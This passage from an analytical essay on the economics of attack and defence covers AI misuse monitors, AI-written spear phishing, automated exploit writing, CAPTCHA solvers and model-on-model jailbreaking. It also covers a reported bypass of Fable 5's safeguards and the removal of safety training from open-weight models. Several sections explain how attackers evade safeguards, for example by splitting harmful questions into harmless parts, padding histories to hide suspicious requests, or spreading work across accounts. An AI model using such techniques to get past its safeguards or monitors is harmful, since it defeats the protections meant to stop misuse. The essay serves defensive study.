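The pharmacy spammers earned about 0.0004 cents per message. To cover the price of an account, they would have had to send at least 25,000 messages from it if it used a British number, and more than a million if it used a Japanese one. The defender can therefore make up for cheap accounts by closing them sooner. An attacker loses only ten cents when this happens, but an honest user whose account is closed by mistake may lose years of correspondence.

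### Accounts and monitoring at AI companies

AI companies can ban accounts for misuse, but the Boko Haram teams that Antonia Juelich studied moved to another account. Verified access, such as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5 to chosen partners, is stricter. An approved organization can't easily replace its access after a ban, so it has something to lose. But verified access also shuts out legitimate researchers whom the company has not approved, which is easier to justify for a few dangerous uses than for a whole chatbot.

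Both measures depend on noticing misuse, which may be hard to see in any one request. For example, the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company could detect misuse better by looking at everything a user has asked.

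To find questions worth protecting, the researchers first had a model write thousands of candidates. They kept questions that weak models usually got wrong, because an attacker gains nothing from a stronger model if one that anyone can download already knows the answer. Safety-trained models also had to refuse the questions, or there would be no safeguard to test. Finally, several strong models had to give the same answer when they were willing to answer. About 1% of the candidates survived, which left 50 biology questions and a smaller set on cybersecurity.

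GPT-5 correctly answered only 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of the others. The researchers then had a weak model break each question into harmless-looking parts, put these to GPT-5, and combine the replies. This raised the score to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the most successful ordinary jailbreak tested. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, and agreement between models is an imperfect sign that an answer is correct. The test also provides little evidence of whether someone could use the answers to carry out a real project.

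The parts were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the divided questions. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

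Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that assesses users rather than single requests. It keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, however old, because a patient attacker can hide a suspicious request from a monitor that checks only recent ones by following it with a hundred ordinary requests. A second model evaluates the saved requests together, and if it classifies the user as dangerous, the service refuses all their further requests. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests.

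For the small Llama Guard model, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. For a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, presumably because that model detected connections between separate questions better. Mixing in many harmless requests still caused the monitor to flag far more innocent users.

Even a better monitor could ban mostly innocent people if it acted automatically, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and the monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 80 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones. A company could use such a monitor to decide whose conversations a person should review or whom to ask for identification, but it could hardly ban everyone it flags.

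The benchmark also assumes that each attacker uses only one account. An attacker with several could split up their activity so that the monitor has only part of the history to check. Brown and colleagues don't test this, but they point out that every new account takes effort and may need another payment method, that banks already check their customers' identities, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their work into plausible requests and Anthropic found and banned their accounts. This shows that a company can sometimes link such requests, but Anthropic didn't say how the attackers had spread them across accounts.

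If phone checks were the only obstacle, ten more accounts would cost an American attacker $2.60. That would matter to a scammer who needs thousands of accounts a week, but it wouldn't stop somebody with one project and a dozen questions.

### When a charge works

Suppose an attacker expects to earn e from each attempt after paying the existing costs, and an honest user gets a benefit worth h from each use. A new charge costs the attacker a and the honest user b. It keeps attackers out and honest users in when

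**a > e and b < h**

Attackers with thin margins, such as spammers, have a small e, and they usually operate at high volume. An attacker who needs only one success can have a large e. Someone who would pay $10,000 for an answer and has a 1% chance of getting it with each request expects to gain $100 per request. Deterring that person would take a charge of more than $100 per request, which would drive away nearly all of a chatbot's customers first.

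A charge can fail even when e is tiny, if attackers have found a cheaper way to pay it. Hijacked computers, hired CAPTCHA solvers and free phone numbers all reduce a to far below b. Costly identities are harder to get around, and they also make limits and bans effective, because an attacker who loses one has to buy another. Defenders also have the most room to improve with these identities, as Google found when it stopped treating all phone numbers alike.

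How much a charge inconveniences honest users depends partly on how often the defender imposes it. Back suggested making puzzles harder only while a server is overloaded. Duke shows its Anubis check mainly to visitors from outside its network. Anyone it blocks by mistake can write to library staff, who usually reply within five working days.

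## What happens when automation makes tailored attacks cheap?

A skilled attacker needs about half an hour to research one person and write an email tailored to them. Few people are worth that much of a criminal's time, so the labor has protected most people from tailored attacks. Language models can now do much of this work for a few cents.

Suppose an attack made by hand costs h per target, so that attacking N people costs hN. In Herley's terms, this attack is non-scalable. A program that produces the attacks costs F to build and a to run for each target, for a total of F + aN. The program is the cheaper choice when

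**N > F / (h − a)**

Well beyond that point, the attacker has much the same economics as someone with a reusable exploit. But the attacker is reusing the program, and each attack it produces can be different, so blocking one of its emails doesn't stop the next. To reduce N, the defender has to find something all the attacks share, such as the server that sends them, or cut the program off from the AI model it uses.

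### Emails written for one person

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to its target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested a tool that searches the web for a person, compiles a profile, and writes and sends the email. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, who thought they were joining a study of targeted marketing. The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups and counted how many in each clicked the link in the email.

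In the generic email, 12% of recipients clicked the link, compared with 54% for both the AI's emails and those written by human experts. Letting a person correct the AI's emails raised the click rate to 56%. In Heiding's earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), AI-written emails did worse than emails by people trained in persuasion.

The groups had only about 25 members each, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could be from about 35% to 71%. A formatting error also changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who got the faulty version clicked, against about 38% of those who got the correct expert email.

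In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the experts wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to their whole group. It did as well as the AI's individually tailored emails, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring helped. An invitation like this would probably work less well on a more varied group.

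*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) describes a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its regular phishing training. A program used open-weight models to write emails to 3,310 people for whom a web search had found some information. A security researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails.

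| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 12% clicked | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Running cost of an AI email | about 5 cents | under 3 cents |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring nearly tripled the click rate. But the search had found nothing about most of the people who got a generic email, and they may differ from the others in other ways. Among people with public information, the generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the subgroup, so tailoring probably helped less than the overall comparison implies. A real attacker might still do better than the program in the study, because the university had warned its staff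 that a phishing exercise was coming and the program used fairly small models.

The human-written emails were more than twice as persuasive but cost far more per click. At 3 cents per email and a 10% click rate, the AI's emails cost 30 cents per click. Writing an email by hand took seven minutes, which costs about $4 at the average US wage, or about $17 per click. Even at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, a click costs over a dollar. The program is therefore the better choice for an attacker who needs many clicks, but writing by hand is probably better for getting one particular person to click.

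### Does the tool pay for itself?

Heiding and colleagues estimated that their tool took 260 hours to develop, or about $16,120 at an engineer's wage. Each email then cost five cents plus about a minute of someone's time. They assumed that writing a tailored email by hand takes half an hour. At US wages, the formula above implies that the tool becomes cheaper than handwriting after about 1,000 emails. At the global average wage, it takes about 15,000, because the labor the tool replaces is cheaper. The researchers put this crossover at around 5,000 people for foreign wages, which seems low given their inputs.

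An attack can be cheaper than the alternative and still lose money. If each victim yields m, a target clicks with probability p, and a click leads to payment with probability q, the attacker recovers the cost of the tool at

**N = F / (mpq − a)**

Heiding and colleagues set m at $136, based on an industry estimate. Nobody has good figures for q, so they used the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers. The first column of results in this table shows their break-even points at the global wage. The second repeats the calculation with the 10% click rate from the German test.

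| Share of clicks that lead to payment | Break-even group, 54% click | Break-even group, 10% click |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 people | about 16,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 people | about 69,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 people | none, since each email loses money |

An attacker who depends on volume could find tens of thousands of targets, but the estimates leave out the work of turning a click into money. If the supply of money mules is the real limit on bank theft, as Herley believes, cheaper emails will increase the number of attempts more than the amount stolen.

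Automatically varying the text of emails also weakens filters that look for known examples. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked. They argue that an attacker who can generate thousands of versions will get past such filters. The commercial filter at the German university flagged only one of 3,949 emails from Czybik and colleagues, but the program behind those emails reused a small set of sender names, which could have exposed the campaign if someone had noticed.

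### Exploits for flaws that are already public

When a software company publishes a patch, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues built a system that compared a program before and after a patch and generated an input that would trigger the flaw. It did this for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes.

Language models have since extended this kind of automation to more types of flaw. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly disclosed flaws. GPT-3.5 and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none of them.

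More recent systems are cheap to run. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) presents VulnSage, which takes an alert about a possible flaw and tries to write an exploit for it. VulnSage took about eight minutes and cost 97 cents per alert on average, and $3.49 in the worst case. The average includes failed attempts, so each working exploit cost more. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that examines packages for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript programs. It cost an average of 8.9 cents per package, including packages where it found no exploit.

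Neither system starts from a patch, which would give an attacker more information. But operating systems and browsers are much harder to attack than a small package. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that building exploits with the most capable models often takes a lot of computing, and that these models frequently refuse to help. The prices above cover only the cost of running the systems, not the researchers' work on them.

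Tests on public flaws can overstate a model's ability, because the model may have memorized the answers from discussions of those flaws in its training data. *AXE* (2026) raises this problem about an earlier evaluation. Memorization matters less to an attacker who wants to exploit one of those same flaws, because a memorized exploit works as well as a new one. But it makes the results a poor guide to how well models handle flaws that aren't in their training data.

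### CAPTCHAs solved by machine

Programs that solve CAPTCHAs compete with human workers, who charged about a tenth of a cent per answer in 2010. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that Halligan, a general-purpose solver built on GPT-4o, solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types and cost $2.40 per 100 solutions, about 24 times the human price.

In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) avoided these fees by running free models on their own hardware to attack reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used picture puzzle. Without extra training, the models solved 58% of one type of challenge and 43.5% of another, yet the program passed 92.6% of 500 real sessions. Retries probably explain the difference, since at least one of three independent attempts at 58% would succeed about 93% of the time. They also showed that someone with no technical skills could get past reCAPTCHA by giving an ordinary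 AI assistant instructions in plain language.

Training can improve a solver further. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training raised an open-weight model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%. Training is a one-time cost, and anyone who obtains a copy of the trained model doesn't have to pay for it.

More varied puzzles are harder for machines. People solve 93.3% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark with 20 types of CAPTCHA. The best result in *CaptchaAgent* (2026) was 46.8%. That system used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so newer models may do better. Even at 46.8%, a program would get through about 92% of the time if a website allowed four independent attempts.

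### AI models that jailbreak other models

Tailoring a jailbreak to each request takes little effort if a program can do it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues studied how well this works when one language model writes the prompts and another is the target, in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They tested more than 600 pairs of models with four attack methods that imitate human jailbreakers. Each attacking model tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers had first removed the attacking models' own refusals so that these wouldn't affect the results.

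More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score x, written as a fraction, into ln(x / (1 − x)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For a typical target, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded, R, followed

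**ln(R / (1 − R)) = 1.73δ − 0.79**

When the two models have equal scores, δ is zero and the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 80% succeeds on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. If the scores are reversed, the attacker succeeds on about 8%.

An AI company's safeguards can therefore become weaker without any change to its own model. When someone releases a more capable open-weight model, attackers can use it against every existing system, so Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest their systems after each such release. The same trend suggests that people will find models harder to jailbreak as the models surpass them in capability. This forecast relies on the rough assumption that a human jailbreaker is equivalent to a model that scores 89.8% on the test.

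Four early Llama models from Meta were exceptions to this trend. They resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them for safety, but some also refused harmless requests. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant than its capability alone would suggest, though the model may be less useful to honest users.

The four methods don't cover everything an attacker might do. A person who finds a trick that works on one request can try it on the next, and a model trained specifically to find jailbreaks might do much better than its test score implies. The most capable target was OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated search had defeated two deployed classifiers for a few hundred dollars in queries. The search had taken months to develop and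 used accounts exempt from bans.

### Do the defender's costs fall as fast?

Defenders can use most of the same tools. Their cost of finding flaws should fall about as fast as the attackers', because anyone who maintains software can run an exploit-writing program on it first. Checking 100,000 Node.js packages at 8.9 cents each would cost about $8,900. One organization could pay for this and report the results to every maintainer, so defenders, too, would need to do the work only once. But they have to deal with every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one that they missed.

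Fixing flaws is harder to automate than exploiting them. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, and it only has to work once, while a patch has to close every route to the flaw without breaking the program for anyone who relies on it. Some systems do automate patching. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes systems in which separate AI agents locate a fault, write a patch and check it, and a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, produced systems that both find and patch flaws. But if a model drafts a patch for a dollar and a maintainer who earns $60 an hour spends an hour reviewing it, the patch still costs $61, almost all of it for the review.

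Defenders can also use language models to screen email. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, even a filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate email would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes. Detection also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o recognized only 15% of the AI-written emails from the experiment.

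Screening costs $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, and the defender has to pay for every legitimate message as well, while the attacker pays only for the attacks. With the middle estimate of q and a 54% click rate, each tailored email would steal $1.72 on average, so even a perfect filter would pay for itself only if at least two to five emails in every thousand were attacks of this kind. It would break even at a lower rate of attack if one click could let an intruder into a whole company, or if a cheaper filter first cleared the obviously safe messages. Heiding and colleagues are more optimistic and estimate that most of the models they tested would already prevent losses greater than their running costs. Attackers can use these models too, and Heiding and Lermen point out that an attacker can revise an email until it passes the detector.

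AI developers can run automated attacks before release and train their classifiers on the successful ones. How much this saves depends on whether the classifier learns to block only those examples or the whole technique behind them. Suppose a program produces 10,000 different jailbreaks for five cents each, or $500. Paying an analyst $30 an hour to spend five minutes on each would cost the developer $25,000. If retraining the classifier once for $5,000 instead blocks them all and forces the attacker to spend $16,000 on a new program, the developer spends less than the attacker.

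Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 seems to have achieved something like this for the technique Amazon's researchers reported, and it took less than three weeks. But cheaper training doesn't help honest users whose harmless requests the classifier blocks.

Some protections don't depend on recognizing the attack. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, limiting what each account can do, and separating parts of a network so that intruders can't move freely between them. These measures make a click less useful to the attacker and cost the same whether the attacker sends one version of an email or ten thousand. At a 10% click rate, reducing the share of clicks that lead to payment from 2.35% to 0.6% would make the attacker lose money on every email, even with a tool that someone else had paid for.

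## How quickly can the defender change the target?

The longer an exploit keeps working, the larger N becomes in the cost formula, and the less each success costs the attacker.

The delay before the defender closes an exploit has three parts. The defender has to notice the exploit, which takes D days, and build a fix, which takes B days. The fix then has to reach the targets. Some get it sooner than others, so let W be their average wait in days. If attackers make r attempts a day, spread evenly over the targets, then

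**N = r × (D + B + W)**

Here, N is the number of attempts on targets that don't yet have the fix. Suppose half the targets get the fix at once and the other half get it after 20 days. Attackers then have half as many targets for 20 days. This gives them as many useful attempts as they would get in ten more days against all the targets, and ten days is also the average wait for the fix.

The table uses the same attacker as the first worked example, with a discovery cost of $10,000, ten cents per attempt and a 50% success rate. It assumes 1,000 attempts a day.

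| Target | D | B | W | N | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10,000 | $2.20 |
| Same service, fix built in half the time | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8,000 | $2.70 |
| Same service, exploit noticed within a day | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6,000 | $3.53 |
| Software that customers update themselves | 5 | 4 | 41 | 50,000 | $0.60 |
| Product that nobody can change | 5 | – | forever | no limit | falls toward $0.20 |

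Building the fix two days faster adds 50 cents to the attacker's cost per success on the hosted service. It would add only about two cents for the software that customers update themselves, because nearly all the delay there comes after the fix is built.

A small r often comes with a large D, because the defender has little to notice.

### Flaws in read-only memory

In April 2018, the security researcher Kate Temkin published an exploit for the Nintendo Switch games console. Nintendo could not fix the flaw it used in any of the consoles already sold, which numbered about 15 million according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*.

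The Nintendo Switch flaw was in the boot ROM, the first program the console's main chip runs when it powers up. Chip makers put this program in read-only memory so that malicious software can't alter it, but then the manufacturer can't alter it either. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that Nvidia, which designed the chip, could make small corrections in the factory but none afterwards.

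Nintendo seems to have fixed new consoles quickly. By July, a well-known Switch hacker called SciresM was reporting that some units in shops had protected chips, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). The older consoles remained vulnerable. If Nintendo then sold another 15 million protected consoles, half of all Switches would be safe, but there would still be 15 million vulnerable ones, minus any that broke. An attacker who picked consoles at random would fail half the time. But most people who wanted this exploit were owners who wanted to run unofficial software on their own machines, and they could keep an old console or buy one second-hand.

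The exploit requires physical access to the console while it starts up, so c is very high for a criminal in another country and close to zero for the owner.

Temkin had told Nvidia about the flaw in advance and planned to publish the details on June 15. She published in April instead, as her agreement with Nvidia allowed, because another group had made the flaw public. She argued that once an exploit for an unfixable flaw is circulating, malicious people will work out the rest, and the public is better off informed. An embargo normally gives the company time to protect existing customers, but because consoles already sold couldn't be fixed, this one could only have given Nintendo time to put more protected consoles in the shops.

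Nintendo could not close the exploit, but it still controlled its online service. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that the company might be able to detect modified consoles and bar them from online play, and SciresM warned that people who played pirated games online could be banned. Nintendo could therefore make the exploit riskier to use for anyone who wanted to play with other people online.

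### Pay-TV cards and Black Sunday

Pay-TV companies expected pirates to break their systems, so they made the part that would be broken cheap to replace. *Copyright and DRM* explains that they put the expensive descrambling circuits in the set-top box and the secrets in a plastic smart card. After a break, they could post every subscriber a new card without replacing the boxes.

A new card still cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so companies didn't want to replace cards more than once a year. Replacing a $5 card for five million subscribers would cost $25 million. Pirates could copy a new card within months. If copying took three months and the company replaced its cards yearly, pirates had nine months to sell copies.

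The companies therefore looked for ways to change the cards already in people's homes. The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV could reprogram its cards through the broadcast signal, and it used this in a four-year fight over its "H" cards, which it had supplied with receivers from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) gives the sequence, mostly from sources among the pirates:

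1. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched each card for pirate code and damaged any card that had it.
2. Pirates responded by making their modified cards read-only, so that DirecTV could no longer write to them.
3. DirecTV sent a few bytes of new data to every card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject cards that lacked it. Pirates had to add the data by hand or make their cards writable again.
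4. DirecTV repeated this until it had made 63 updates. By November 2000, pirates had realized that the scattered bytes added up to a program that could disable their cards on command.
5. On Sunday, January 21, 2001, DirecTV gave the command. It put an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once, so the pirates couldn't erase it.

Pirates called the day Black Sunday. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* reports one website's estimate that 75 to 80% of hacked cards were affected. That figure comes from the pirates, as DirecTV declined to confirm that it had done anything.

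A broadcast reaches every receiver at once, which cut the average wait to almost nothing. DirecTV had more trouble detecting the pirates. A company spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that DirecTV couldn't tell whether someone was using a hacked card, because receivers sent back only billing information over a phone line. The company had to obtain pirate cards and study them. Government agents sometimes had better information because they sold cards undercover. According to the US Department of Justice, customs agents in one operation sold 3,195 illegal cards to dealers and 382 to individuals, and in July 1999 DirecTV electronically shut down those sold through the agents' website.

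Workarounds for Black Sunday were on sale within months. Before it, a pirate viewer needed one modified card, which had cost about $325 to $425 on the black market in 1999. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes a method that also required a dedicated PC, a card programmer, an extra circuit board and several programs. These requirements raised c steeply, but the PC also kept the damaged card away from the satellite signal, so DirecTV could not attack these viewers the same way again. People who already used a PC in place of a card had reportedly not noticed Black Sunday.

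DirecTV seems to have been ready to attack in November but waited more than two months, which puzzled the pirates. *Copyright and DRM* suggests why a broadcaster might wait. A pirate who gains many customers drives his competitors out of business, and when his cards all fail at once, he loses his reputation with many more people. If the broadcaster waits too long, the pirate may earn enough to become a lasting problem. It is not known whether DirecTV reasoned this way, but Black Sunday fell a week before the Super Bowl, when pirate viewers would have been most annoyed to lose their picture.

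A defender who waits like this lets N grow in order to weaken the next attack. This makes sense when each use of the exploit costs the defender only a subscription, but it would be reckless if a single use could kill people.

### Unknown flaws and slow updates

Most software companies can send every customer a fix over the internet, but only once they know about the flaw. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million Windows computers for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed. They identified 18, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits and estimated an average life of 6.9 years.

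The estimates differ partly because Bilge and Dumitraş counted from the first attack they could find, while Ablon and Bogart counted from the flaw's discovery, whether or not anyone then exploited it. Bilge and Dumitraş could also find only attacks on flaws that somebody later made public. Exploits kept in a private collection and rarely used probably last longer than ones that criminals use every day.

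Many customers are slow to install fixes. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations fully repaired only about 54% of known flaws in network-edge devices, such as VPN equipment, over the year, and that the median repair took 32 days. Attacks can become much more common while they wait. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. When r rises that much, one day without the update adds more to N than many months in which only a few people knew about the flaw.

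### Rapid response

A company that hosts an AI model can replace a filter for all its users at once, so the delay comes from noticing a jailbreak and building the new filter. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how much a developer could do after seeing one example of a new jailbreak technique. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers began with six known jailbreaking strategies and gave the defender one successful example of each. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations and ordinary harmless requests to retrain a small classifier that screens what users send. They adjusted its threshold so that it would block about as many harmless requests as it did before retraining.

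Researchers tested the defense on new attacks that used the same six strategies, and on variants that the defender had not seen. For example, if a strategy hid the request in one code, the variant used a different code. Averaged over three target models, the attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% for the familiar strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. About 12% of all attacks still succeeded when the classifier trained only on the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations.

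In the cost formula, a 93.6% drop in s makes each success about 15 times as expensive for someone who adapts an old jailbreak. This increase matters far more to a business that sells thousands of answers than to someone who wants only one.

Real attackers would also keep adapting, while the variants in this test were fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues warned that people who know how the defense works might design jailbreaks around it. They also assumed that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after the model gives it. If nobody notices the first successful jailbreak, the developer has no example to train on.

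Even with quick detection, a few harmful answers will get out before the defender can respond. The researchers therefore thought rapid response worked best when each failure does little damage or the attacker needs a long series of answers. They considered it inadequate on its own if one answer could cause substantial harm.

The models in the experiment are now old, and the harmful requests came from a standard test set. By 2026, Anthropic had to respond to a reported jailbreak of a far more capable model while the US government waited for the result.

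### Three weeks in June

Fable 5 was the first "Mythos"-class model that Anthropic released to the public. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered existing safeguards inadequate for such a model and let only a handful of organizations use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from several news reports and unnamed sources. The later dates come from Anthropic.

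| Date in 2026 | Event | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Anthropic, Axios |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns senior officials of a way past the safeguards | Press reports cited by Nolan |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone | Anthropic, Nolan |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
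| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls | Anthropic |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | Anthropic |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what led to the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not mentioned a national security threat before then. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Politico, Amodei had argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group was already using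 it, but the publication could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this.

The bypass itself is better documented. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and she published her own account, which Kahn (2026) summarizes in *‘Fix this code’*. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in a piece of faulty code but agreed to repair it. The model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could learn from the repairs where the flaws were. Amazon's researchers then did some manual work to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the patches.

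Moussouris wrote that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders, who need this kind of help. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the export controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way.

Anthropic nevertheless trained its new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks. So Moussouris was right that a fix would have a downside, even if the 99% figure is accurate. The size of that downside depends on how often programmers get blocked and how much worse the older model's answers are.

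Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government's decision to lift the controls suggests that officials were satisfied, but it doesn't confirm the 99% figure. Anthropic did not explain how it trained the classifier, so it is unclear how closely the training followed the method of Peng and colleagues.

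Each part of this exploit's lifespan was short. Outside researchers found the bypass and the White House heard about it within two days of the release, although Kahn could not establish when Amazon first told Anthropic. The fix took at most 18 days from the order, including time spent on negotiations and government testing.

The shutdown also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5 to zero while Anthropic was building the fix. This is the most thorough way to limit N, but it also cut off every honest user of a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Whether the shutdown was worth it depends on what attackers could do instead. Anthropic found that eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the only working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, an attacker lost nothing by switching to another model for those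 two and a half weeks. If officials had evidence of something more serious, they have not published it.

A less drastic response would have been to start with a crude filter that blocked the technique but raised many false alarms, and refine the filter later. Anthropic now says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and that it is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A host can also undo an overreaction. Later that summer, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind another classifier so that it would allow more harmless biology questions, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

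Frequent changes make the safeguards harder for outsiders to evaluate. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* pointed out that any test score taken with the classifiers on can become outdated, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The same is true of a jailbreaker's success rate.

### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because nobody else had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that once people have downloaded it. The old files keep working, as do the first 15 million Switches, but unlike the consoles, the files don't wear out and anyone can copy them.

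Users can also remove the safeguards themselves. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports stripping the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from their attacking models as a routine step before their experiments. A model's refusals may therefore deter a casual user, but a skilled one can remove them with very little effort.

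In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a defense that doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. They removed text about biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had little dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to release. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. That was more than ten times what earlier protections had withstood, and the models did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

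However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt. The models were small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones that can infer more of the missing material. Filtering would be harder to apply to cybersecurity, because the knowledge that lets a model repair code also lets it find flaws. If one well-funded group manages to retrain a filtered model, it can publish the new model so that nobody else has to repeat the work.

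Open-weight models also limit what recalling a hosted model can achieve. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has released earlier K2 models for anyone to download. If attackers have a copy of a model that is good enough for their purpose, shutting down a hosted one mainly affects people who use it for other purposes.

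## Does making every copy different stop an exploit from spreading?

A defender who can't change a product after selling it can still sell copies that differ from one another. With DeCSS, attackers incurred the discovery cost, F, only once. If every copy needed its own exploit, they would incur it again for each copy.

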